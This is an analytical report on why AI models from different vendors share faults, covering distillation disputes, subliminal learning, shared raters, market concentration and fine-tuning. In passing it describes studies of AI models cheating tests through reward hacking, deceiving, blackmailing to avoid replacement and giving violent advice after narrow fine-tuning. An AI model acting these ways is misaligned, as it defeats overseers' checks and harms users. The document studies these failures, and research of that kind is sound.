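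In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises as the claim that larger networks encode the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from words and another from pictures. Later work has narrowed this claim. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the agreement that holds up is local, meaning that networks agree on which items are close to one another. Researchers measure it by taking one item, listing its nearest items (ten, say) in each of two networks, and counting how many appear on both lists.

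*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two possible reasons why separately trained models develop similar representations. Training may favour simple solutions, and few solutions can perform many tasks at once. Both reasons would apply to any developer who trains large networks on many tasks, although the extent of the convergence is unclear, according to the paper. Models with similar representations can also behave differently. For example, two models can both encode "hidden invoice" close to "fraud" but differ in whether they would hide an invoice.

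Text about AI could have a more direct effect on dispositions. A model trained on thousands of stories about machines that resist shutdown might learn that this is how an AI acts. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) provide some evidence for this mechanism in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained small base models on invented documents that presented one animal as the one people love most, and the models acquired the preference. But a preference for an animal is very different from a habit of resisting shutdown, and the experiment doesn't show how much existing writing about AI has shaped commercial models.

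Developers can filter such text or add documents that describe better conduct. They have less control over earlier models' answers, which people post all over the web. A developer that collects web pages therefore trains partly on its rivals' output without meaning to.

### Copying a rival's answers

Some developers deliberately make one model resemble another through distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The method is common and often legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When the teacher belongs to a rival, distillation could give two vendors' models the same habits.

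The public dispute over this practice began in January 2025, when OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have improperly used output from OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

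*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports much larger numbers, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. It also alleges that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, used Claude to judge other models' outputs, filter training data and write training tasks. Claude's preferences could influence a model in this way even if the model never copied Claude's answers.

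Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If this is true, a buyer who had switched from Claude to Kimi could still have been receiving answers from Claude.

The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations the same month in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). It names six Chinese companies and says they drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Some of its details look wrong. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

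China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry defended the practice more than it denied the charges in detail. If it is right about the American firms, companies in both countries are copying each other's models.

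Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's training they made up. Recent release delays don't show this either, because Washington was restricting access to overseas data centres while OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their blocks. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the tighter blocks were holding up Chinese releases, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely.

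An earlier paper, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), looked for copying by comparing models' answers and using trick prompts to see whether a model would misstate its identity. Most models showed strong signs of distillation, but Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao did not. The method probably overstates deliberate copying, because a model can also learn to call itself ChatGPT from conversations that people posted online.

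### Do dispositions travel with the answers?

Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers and trained a student model on them. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

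The effect appeared reliably when teacher and student were copies of the same OpenAI model. It mostly failed when they had different base models. A mathematical argument explains why a common starting point helps. Suppose the student has weights w (the numbers that define a network) and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is proportional to

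dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject at all therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the two networks started from different weights, the argument gives no such guarantee.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference for an animal acts largely as a single shift in a network's internal activity. The shift leaves traces in the numbers the teacher model writes, and a student model with the same base model can reproduce those traces by learning the same shift. A different network encodes the preference differently, so it learns little from the traces. This is compatible with local convergence, because two networks can represent the same concepts as similar while encoding each one differently.

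The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised one model's rate of naming the wolf from about 9% to 50%, but the rate was only 13% when they removed the system prompt used in training. They found the effect only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues later produced it without LoRA in a small model.

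Tang and colleagues also showed that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
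| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer also occurred between different models, but it was far weaker, and skills may not transfer between them at all. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters by learning from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions when both were the same Qwen model. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

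In a second form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. This method passed on the preference in 26 of the 30 pairs of different models that Tang and colleagues tested. A company has those probabilities when it distils its own models, but usually not when it secretly collects a rival's written answers. This is one more reason to expect models from the same vendor to resemble one another.

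Distillation may be harmful even between unrelated models. Rivals want reasoning and code, which carry much more information than random numbers do. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to meet a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and general reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They then trained three smaller models with different base models on those answers and gave them business decisions that involved a risk of harm.

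A student from IBM's Granite family avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the other. For a small Qwen student, the rates were 59% and 31%. The gap remained when another model first reworded the answers. Later training on human preferences made both tested students more cautious, but some of the teacher's influence remained. The difference between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unaltered one shrank from 15 points to 13 for Qwen and from 17 to 7 for Granite.

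The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher. The researchers had also deliberately exaggerated the teachers' dispositions, so ordinary differences between vendors' models might transfer more weakly. The students' willingness to help with openly harmful requests followed no consistent pattern, so not every disposition transferred. Anthropic similarly says that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to models distilled from Claude. A distilled model could therefore pick up some of its teacher's judgement under pressure but not the teacher's refusals. It may also inherit a disproportionate share of the teacher's mistakes, as *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found.

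### Shared raters and shared rewards

After the first stage of training, developers buy tasks for their models to practise on and pay people to compare the models' answers. If two developers use the same supplier, both models learn what the same raters like. Raters who prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know" would push both models towards bluffing.

Ratings can also pass on traits that nobody rated. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge's choices between pairs of answers could transmit an unrelated liking for an animal, and that swapping the choices reduced the effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a teacher model to select rated pairs that slightly favoured a hidden trait. Training on those pairs strengthened the trait even in different student models. A common supplier could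 therefore influence models built on unrelated base models, although the researchers in this experiment selected the pairs on purpose.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many suppliers the leading developers share. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Developers can hire different raters or write their own tasks, though doing so costs money.

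Developers also use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Rewards are easiest to assign when a program can check the result, so many developers train on mathematics with known answers and code with automatic tests. Suppose an honest repair to a program passes the tests 40% of the time, and a trick that detects the tests passes 90% of the time. Any model that tries both will be rewarded more often for the trick. Two developers who share no data could therefore teach their models the same kind of cheating.

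Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker range from under 1% to over 60%, which suggests that this pressure is common but that developers can resist much of it. They can hide some of the tests, inspect how a model reached its result, or withhold the reward when they find a trick. None of these measures solves the underlying problem that a reward depends on what the checker can detect.

### The same benchmarks and similar rules

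Public benchmarks have a comparable effect on whole companies. Suppose a multiple-choice test with four options gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average, so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance. Developers who want the top score therefore have a reason to train models to guess. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage, because blind guesses would then average zero points.

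The evidence that benchmarks make models alike is mostly circumstantial. More accurate models make more similar mistakes, but shared training text or distillation could also explain that. A developer can use private tests that reward admitting uncertainty, though its models may fall in the public rankings.

Published behaviour rules are probably a weaker cause. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's specification both include honesty as a standard, and similar rules should produce similar intentions. But OpenAI's five models often disagreed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues despite sharing one specification, and Claude's constitution didn't prevent deception in AISI's cybersecurity test. If behaviour can vary that much under one company's document, a loose resemblance between two companies' documents can't explain much of the similarity in how their models behave.

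### Which causes can a buyer escape?

A buyer can choose a vendor whose model doesn't share a base model or a teacher model with the current one. A firm that dislikes one of Claude's habits, for example, has more reason to try a model that wasn't trained on Claude's answers than one that was. But a model's origin can be hard to find out. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that a company can download an open model, adapt it and sell it under a new name.

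Only developers can change their raters, practice tasks, reward checks, internal benchmarks and behaviour rules, or decide which texts to leave out of training. A buyer may find a vendor that made different choices, but if every vendor uses the same raters or rewards the same shortcut, switching vendors won't help.

Separately trained models resemble one another partly because today's large models all learn from human writing, and because developers can reward in training only what a person or a program can check. Both conditions would still apply to a vendor with its own raters, tasks and rules, so a fault that comes from either is likely to reappear, to some degree, in any model the buyer chooses.

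## How many independent suppliers of frontier AI are there?

A firm that needs an AI agent for demanding work can choose among roughly four to six developers. Fewer than that are independent, because rival developers' models share mistakes. Many other AI products run on another company's model, so they add less choice than they seem to.

### Which developers are close enough to the best?

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* scores more than 250 models on a common index of ability. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Before those two models came out, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, so Google belongs in the same group. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 50, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max 43. The next score was 36.

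A cut-off of 50 includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Lowering it to 45 adds Moonshot, and 40 adds Alibaba. The gap below Alibaba's Qwen4 Max makes 40 a natural cut-off, but the right one depends on the job.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which compares the documents and other work that models produce, rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. The margin of error was about 26 points for each model, so a firm with this kind of work could treat the two as equally able. Kimi is also cheap, at $3.68 per task on the main index, compared with $26.54 for the top-scoring version of Fable 5.2.

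Both rankings measure ability. A firm that also requires a low rate of cheating may have fewer candidates, since Gray Swan's tests found large differences in that rate even between models from the same developer.

### Different products, same base model

Below the leading developers, there are many more brands than models. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu (2026) lists Western companies that built products by further training Moonshot's Kimi models. Cursor built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5. The American company Cognition and the British company Cosine built their software engineering agents on Kimi models, and the legal AI company Harvey built its model Tenet on Kimi K3.

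Xinhua has an interest in showing that Chinese models succeed abroad, but other reporting supports the claim about Cursor. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and the two companies now work together on the Grok models. If Cursor moved its products to Grok, a customer who wanted to avoid Kimi would gain an option, but the number of independent base models would stay the same.

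A firm that switches from Cursor to Cognition may therefore change vendors but end up with a closely related model. Artificial Analysis labels some of these relationships. For example, it lists Quasar 438B as a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and HyperNova 60B as a version of an open model from OpenAI. But buyers can't count on finding such a label.

Sometimes the end customer doesn't choose the model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

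A pricing experiment suggests that the model behind a product matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated markets in which four competing firms each let an AI model set their prices. The models came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the researchers measured collusion by the firms' profits. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. If four vendors of pricing software all resold one model, their customers would therefore be in the more collusive kind of market. The researchers used each provider's cheapest model with little reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

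### Investors, clouds and chips

Developers with their own base models still depend on many of the same companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to collect over 13,000 public documents and extract the business relationships they describe. OpenAI clustered with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. One of the documents puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at more than $13 billion. Reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI range from about $20 billion to $100 billion.

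The leading developers also rely on the same few hardware companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one firm supplies about 86% of the specialised chips that run AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins those chips to their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Two products built on the same base model start from the same weights, so a fault in those weights is likely to appear in both unless further training removes it. Training one model on another's answers can also pass on faults, but the tie is weaker. Wu reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 and other open models to begin the post-training of its own model, Inkling. Some of Kimi's habits could have passed to Inkling that way, as they can in distillation.

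Running on the same Nvidia hardware gives two models little reason to share a fault, but it exposes both to the same supply risk. If production stopped at TSMC, every developer might have to ration its service at the same time, and a firm that wanted to replace its agent might find that no rival had capacity for a new customer. Akimitsu argues that losing an input altogether is a bigger danger than a higher price, at least for inputs such as rare metals that make up a tiny part of a chip's cost.

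Investors shared by rival AI suppliers can weaken competition, even though they don't make the suppliers' models behave alike. A company that owns parts of two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other.

Competition authorities have mostly examined these financial and supply ties. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* reports that in 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six firms (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). That July, the CMA, the European Commission and two American agencies issued a joint statement on competition in AI. According to Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*, concern about such partnerships led to detailed reviews.

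More recent work also covers access to customers. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes a CMA inquiry into whether rival AI products can work with Microsoft's business software. It also describes two proceedings that the European Commission opened in January 2026 after designating Google a "gatekeeper". France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) on the market for AI agents. In December, France hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities about AI inputs.

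In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief said that competition among AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. For agent misconduct, that depends on whether the competitors' models behave differently, which we can't learn from knowing who invests in a company or supplies its chips.

### How concentrated is the market?

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares. If four companies have 25% each, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one company has 70% and three have 10% each, it is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

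Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. That number is 4 for the even split and 1.9 for the uneven one, although both markets have four companies.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives the newest shares of business spending on APIs, the connections through which a company's software calls a model. Anthropic's share rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. The squares of the three 2025 shares add up to 2,770. The remaining 12% adds almost nothing if many tiny companies divide it and 144 if one company has it all. Dividing 10,000 by the total gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which was about 3.5 in 2025 and about 2.5 in 2026.

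Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The venture capital firm a16z also has stakes in AI companies, and its survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, the survey covered 100 technology chiefs at very large companies, who expected 2026 shares of 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google.

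A survey of 162 companies by the news site VentureBeat produced yet another ranking. OpenAI's platform was named as the main one for agents by 33% of the companies, Google's by 24% and Anthropic's by 11% (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

Academic estimates avoid the investors' conflict of interest but have other problems. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the HHI fell by more than half in three years, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. The paper calls the latest figure, 2,086, moderately concentrated, which fits the threshold of 2,500 that American agencies used until 2023. Under the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculates a much lower HHI from the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models process on OpenRouter, a platform that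 connects developers to models from dozens of companies.

| Measure | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Akimitsu, usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | At most 8.7 |
| Menlo Ventures, API spending, 2025 | 2,770–2,914 | 3.4–3.6 |
| Menlo Ventures, API spending, 2026 | 4,067–4,092 | 2.4–2.5 |
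| a16z, shares expected for 2026 | 3,457–3,578 | 2.8–2.9 |

The two investors disagree about who leads, but their figures imply a similar number of suppliers, because the HHI doesn't depend on which company holds which share. Shares differ more depending on whether they measure spending or usage. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, processed 78% of tokens in late November. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending, because they cost far more per token.

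Neither measure covers the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to use many models, so it probably overstates variety. Spending understates the use of free models. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, told investigators they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and concludes that the available data aren't always enough to calculate market shares fully.

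A single figure for the whole market also hides differences between kinds of work. In coding, Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies share 70% of a $34 billion market and that one of them has more than half of the whole market. Those shares put the HHI at 2,900 or more, equivalent to at most 3.4 equal-sized suppliers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found that a few commercial providers also dominated translation, legal and health-related work on OpenRouter in 2025.

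Market share is a poor measure of how much choice a single buyer has, because a supplier with 5% of the market is as available as one with 55% if it can take on new customers. The HHI is more useful for judging how far one fault could spread. By Menlo's figures, a fault common to all Claude models would affect work that accounts for over half of business spending on APIs.

### How many suppliers are left after allowing for likeness?

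The formula for the effective number of judges can also be used to adjust a count of suppliers for the correlation between them. With four suppliers and a correlation of 0.4 between each pair, it gives 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or about 1.8 independent suppliers. Six suppliers give 2.0, and even an unlimited number would give only 2.5. At this correlation, the result is similar whether the cut-off on the ability index admits four developers or six.

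Unequal shares lower the number further. If H is the HHI divided by 10,000 and r is the correlation, the effective number is

1 / (H + r × (1 − H)).

With equal shares, this is the same as the earlier formula. Menlo's shares give 1.8 for 2025 and 1.6 for 2026. These figures measure how far the suppliers' errors would average out across all the work businesses give them.

The correlation of 0.4 is borrowed from Kohli, who measured 0.39 when nine models judged pairs of sentences. Nobody has measured the equivalent for misconduct on the job. Rates of cheating differ so much between models that the correlation between their dispositions could be lower. At a correlation of 0.1, four suppliers would count as 3.1 independent ones. If all the models had learned to hide the same kind of failure, the correlation for that failure could be 0.8, and four suppliers would count as 1.2.

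The formula also measures only how much four agents add when a firm combines their answers or uses them to check each other, which is narrower than what a buyer usually wants to know. Similarity between agents matters less when a firm wants to pick the best one. In the earlier model of switching, if agents' total losses have a correlation of 0.4, choosing among four agents gives 77% of the gain from choosing among four independent ones, which is almost as much as three independent agents would give. When the firm wants a second opinion, four agents this similar are worth fewer than two independent ones.

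### Is the choice widening or narrowing?

Open-weight models are the best evidence that choice is widening. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter more than doubled in a year, from 31% in December 2025. Menlo also found that their share of business usage grew from 11% to 19%. *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026), from a trade association for technology companies, cites falling prices and market leaders that rivals keep overtaking. The association's members benefit if regulators agree, but the figures from OpenRouter and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* support its point about turnover.

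A downloaded model also gives the buyer more independence than a closed one. The developer can't withdraw or change the buyer's copy without consent, and if one hosting company performs badly, another can run the same file. OpenRouter counted 131 such companies in 2026, up from 78. They compete on price and reliability, but switching between them doesn't change the agent's dispositions.

Most of this new supply comes from China, whose models accounted for about 66% of usage on OpenRouter in July. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If American accusations of distillation are right, some Chinese models are also less independent of Claude and GPT than they look.

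Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States also offer open-weight models. Amazon, whose Nova models are closed, released a downloadable model called Ergo in December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A buyer who wants to avoid Chinese suppliers therefore has other options. But in November, before Ergo came out, the House committee concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

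The top of the market appears to be narrowing. According to Menlo, the leading developers' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year. Menlo also estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on using AI, or $1.70 for every dollar spent on training models, which implies training costs of about $104 billion. Few new companies can raise enough money to compete at that level.

Developers also withhold some models. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and a firm can't replace its current model with one it can't access. However, a model with similar capabilities can become available soon afterward. The House committee cites an American developer's report that, within five months, an open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level.

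A firm with routine work has probably gained suppliers over the past year, while a firm that needs the most capable models still depends on three or four companies. Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the structure of the market is not settled and depends on how much capital a developer needs and whether models become interchangeable. In the most open of his four scenarios, training becomes cheap and AI models resemble generic drugs, with many suppliers and low prices. But generic versions of a drug have the same active ingredient and much the same side effects, so a buyer trying to avoid a fault in one AI model might find it in every other supplier's model too.

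## Does in-house training produce a different agent?

A firm that finds the same fault in every supplier's model can try to remove it through in-house training. Most firms would modify an existing model (the parent) rather than train one from scratch, so the new agent would keep any of the parent's behavior that the modification doesn't change.

### What a firm can alter, and at what cost

| Method | What it alters | What the agent inherits |
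|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text the model reads before each job | All of the parent's weights |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, so that the model imitates example answers | The base model, and habits the examples don't touch |
| Preference training | Weights, so that the model favours the better of two answers | The same, plus any trait that both answers share |
| Reinforcement learning on the firm's own tasks | Weights, so that the model repeats whatever earned a reward | Habits that the reward doesn't penalise |
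| Continued pretraining | Weights, through more next-word prediction on new text | The parent as a starting point |
| Training from scratch | Everything | Only what comes with shared texts, suppliers and methods |

Instructions cost little beyond the writer's paid time. The computing for supervised fine-tuning is also cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. With 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each and a model with 70 billion parameters, that comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 47 minutes, which costs about $2 if chips rent for $3 an hour. Writing the examples and testing the trained model will cost far more than the computing.

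Preference training also requires two answers to each prompt and someone to compare them. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must attempt long tasks many times in a simulated workplace. Cursor built two coding models on Kimi. Its report on the first, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), describes clusters that can each manage hundreds of thousands of simulated workspaces. The cost of continued pretraining depends on how much new text the firm uses.

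Most firms can't afford to train a model from scratch. According to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), Cursor pretrained a newer model, with over 1.5 trillion parameters, on more than 100,000 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, using 100,000 chips for two months would cost about $430 million.

### Do the parent's habits come back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a trained model to a set of springs. Later training stretches the model away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and a small disturbance lets it slip back. In the paper's theory, a disturbance worsens the model's fit to each earlier set of data in inverse proportion to the size of that set. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the set of examples that taught the model to be safe, the model's fit to those examples should worsen on the order of 10,000 times as much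 as its fit to the pretraining text.

To test this, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. The second approach gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

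In a second experiment, researchers trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training lost their good behaviour faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. This early decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Unsafe examples would undo safety training under almost any theory, so this experiment is weaker evidence about a firm that fine-tunes on ordinary invoices. The models were also small and are now old. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples. It links the decline in safety mainly to examples whose target answers differ sharply from what the aligned model would have written, which suggests that a firm should inspect those first.

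### When does a model get its values?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four small Llama and Qwen models through post-training. At many points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly set the models' stances. When one Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, reaching that level within the first tenth of the training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutral answers barely increased and supportive ones rose by 15 points. The datasets leaned the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat material was neutral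 and 67% of Alpaca's was supportive, although both exist to teach models to follow instructions.

The chatbot in WildChat was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was known for cautious, neutral answers. A firm training its own agent could easily copy the old agent's behavior by accident, since the most convenient training examples may be the old agent's saved work.

Preference training on two popular datasets hardly changed the model's stances, because the two answers in each pair usually took the same stance and differed in style. Bhatia and colleagues then wrote opposed answers to 9,453 prompts and trained the small Llama model to prefer the supportive ones. Support for immigration rose by 53 points with one method (DPO), by 15 with another (SimPO) and not at all with a third (PPO), which penalises departures from the starting model. A firm that wants less cheating would therefore need pairs in which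 one answer cheats and the other doesn't, and a training method that lets the model depart from its starting behaviour.

Google DeepMind reports something similar in much larger models, for conduct rather than stances on immigration. Its researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. These models behaved much like the finished products on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, and a programming task where a model could cheat a timing script. Reinforcement learning seems to have added little to these dispositions, though the researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families.

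In a later update, Google DeepMind reports that deleting bad examples before fine-tuning often works surprisingly poorly. The update examines three "hereditary" traits of Gemini, including blackmail in the replacement simulation. The researchers discuss seven hypotheses for why the traits survive filtering, but the cause is still unclear.

These results suggest that a firm has more influence over an agent's values if it starts from a model that has only been pretrained. The firm then also has to train in all the good behaviour that a finished assistant would already have.

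### Narrow training, broad changes

A small amount of training can also change an agent's conduct far more than the firm intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not give such harmful answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

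The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. In a sentence about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed them, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became worse in both training runs.

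The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's service doesn't let customers stop partway, but training GPT-4o with much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment. Neither method works in every case. When the researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the skill. Part of the reason is that the test itself included questions about harm and safety.

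Training on several other kinds of bad advice has the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that models gave misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after bad sports advice.

A single rate can hide the kind of damage a firm most needs to know about. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each result with its parent on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured the change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

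(new rate − parent's rate) / (1 − parent's rate).

If a parent deceives in 50% of cases and its offspring in 71%, the change is 0.21 / 0.50, or 0.42. Google's Gemma-4-31B changed by an average of only 0.08 across all eight behaviours, but by 0.43 for deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

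Schreiber and Goldstein found more damage in larger models. In the newer study, Domingues and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size, but their largest model has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method couldn't reach much of its unusual design.

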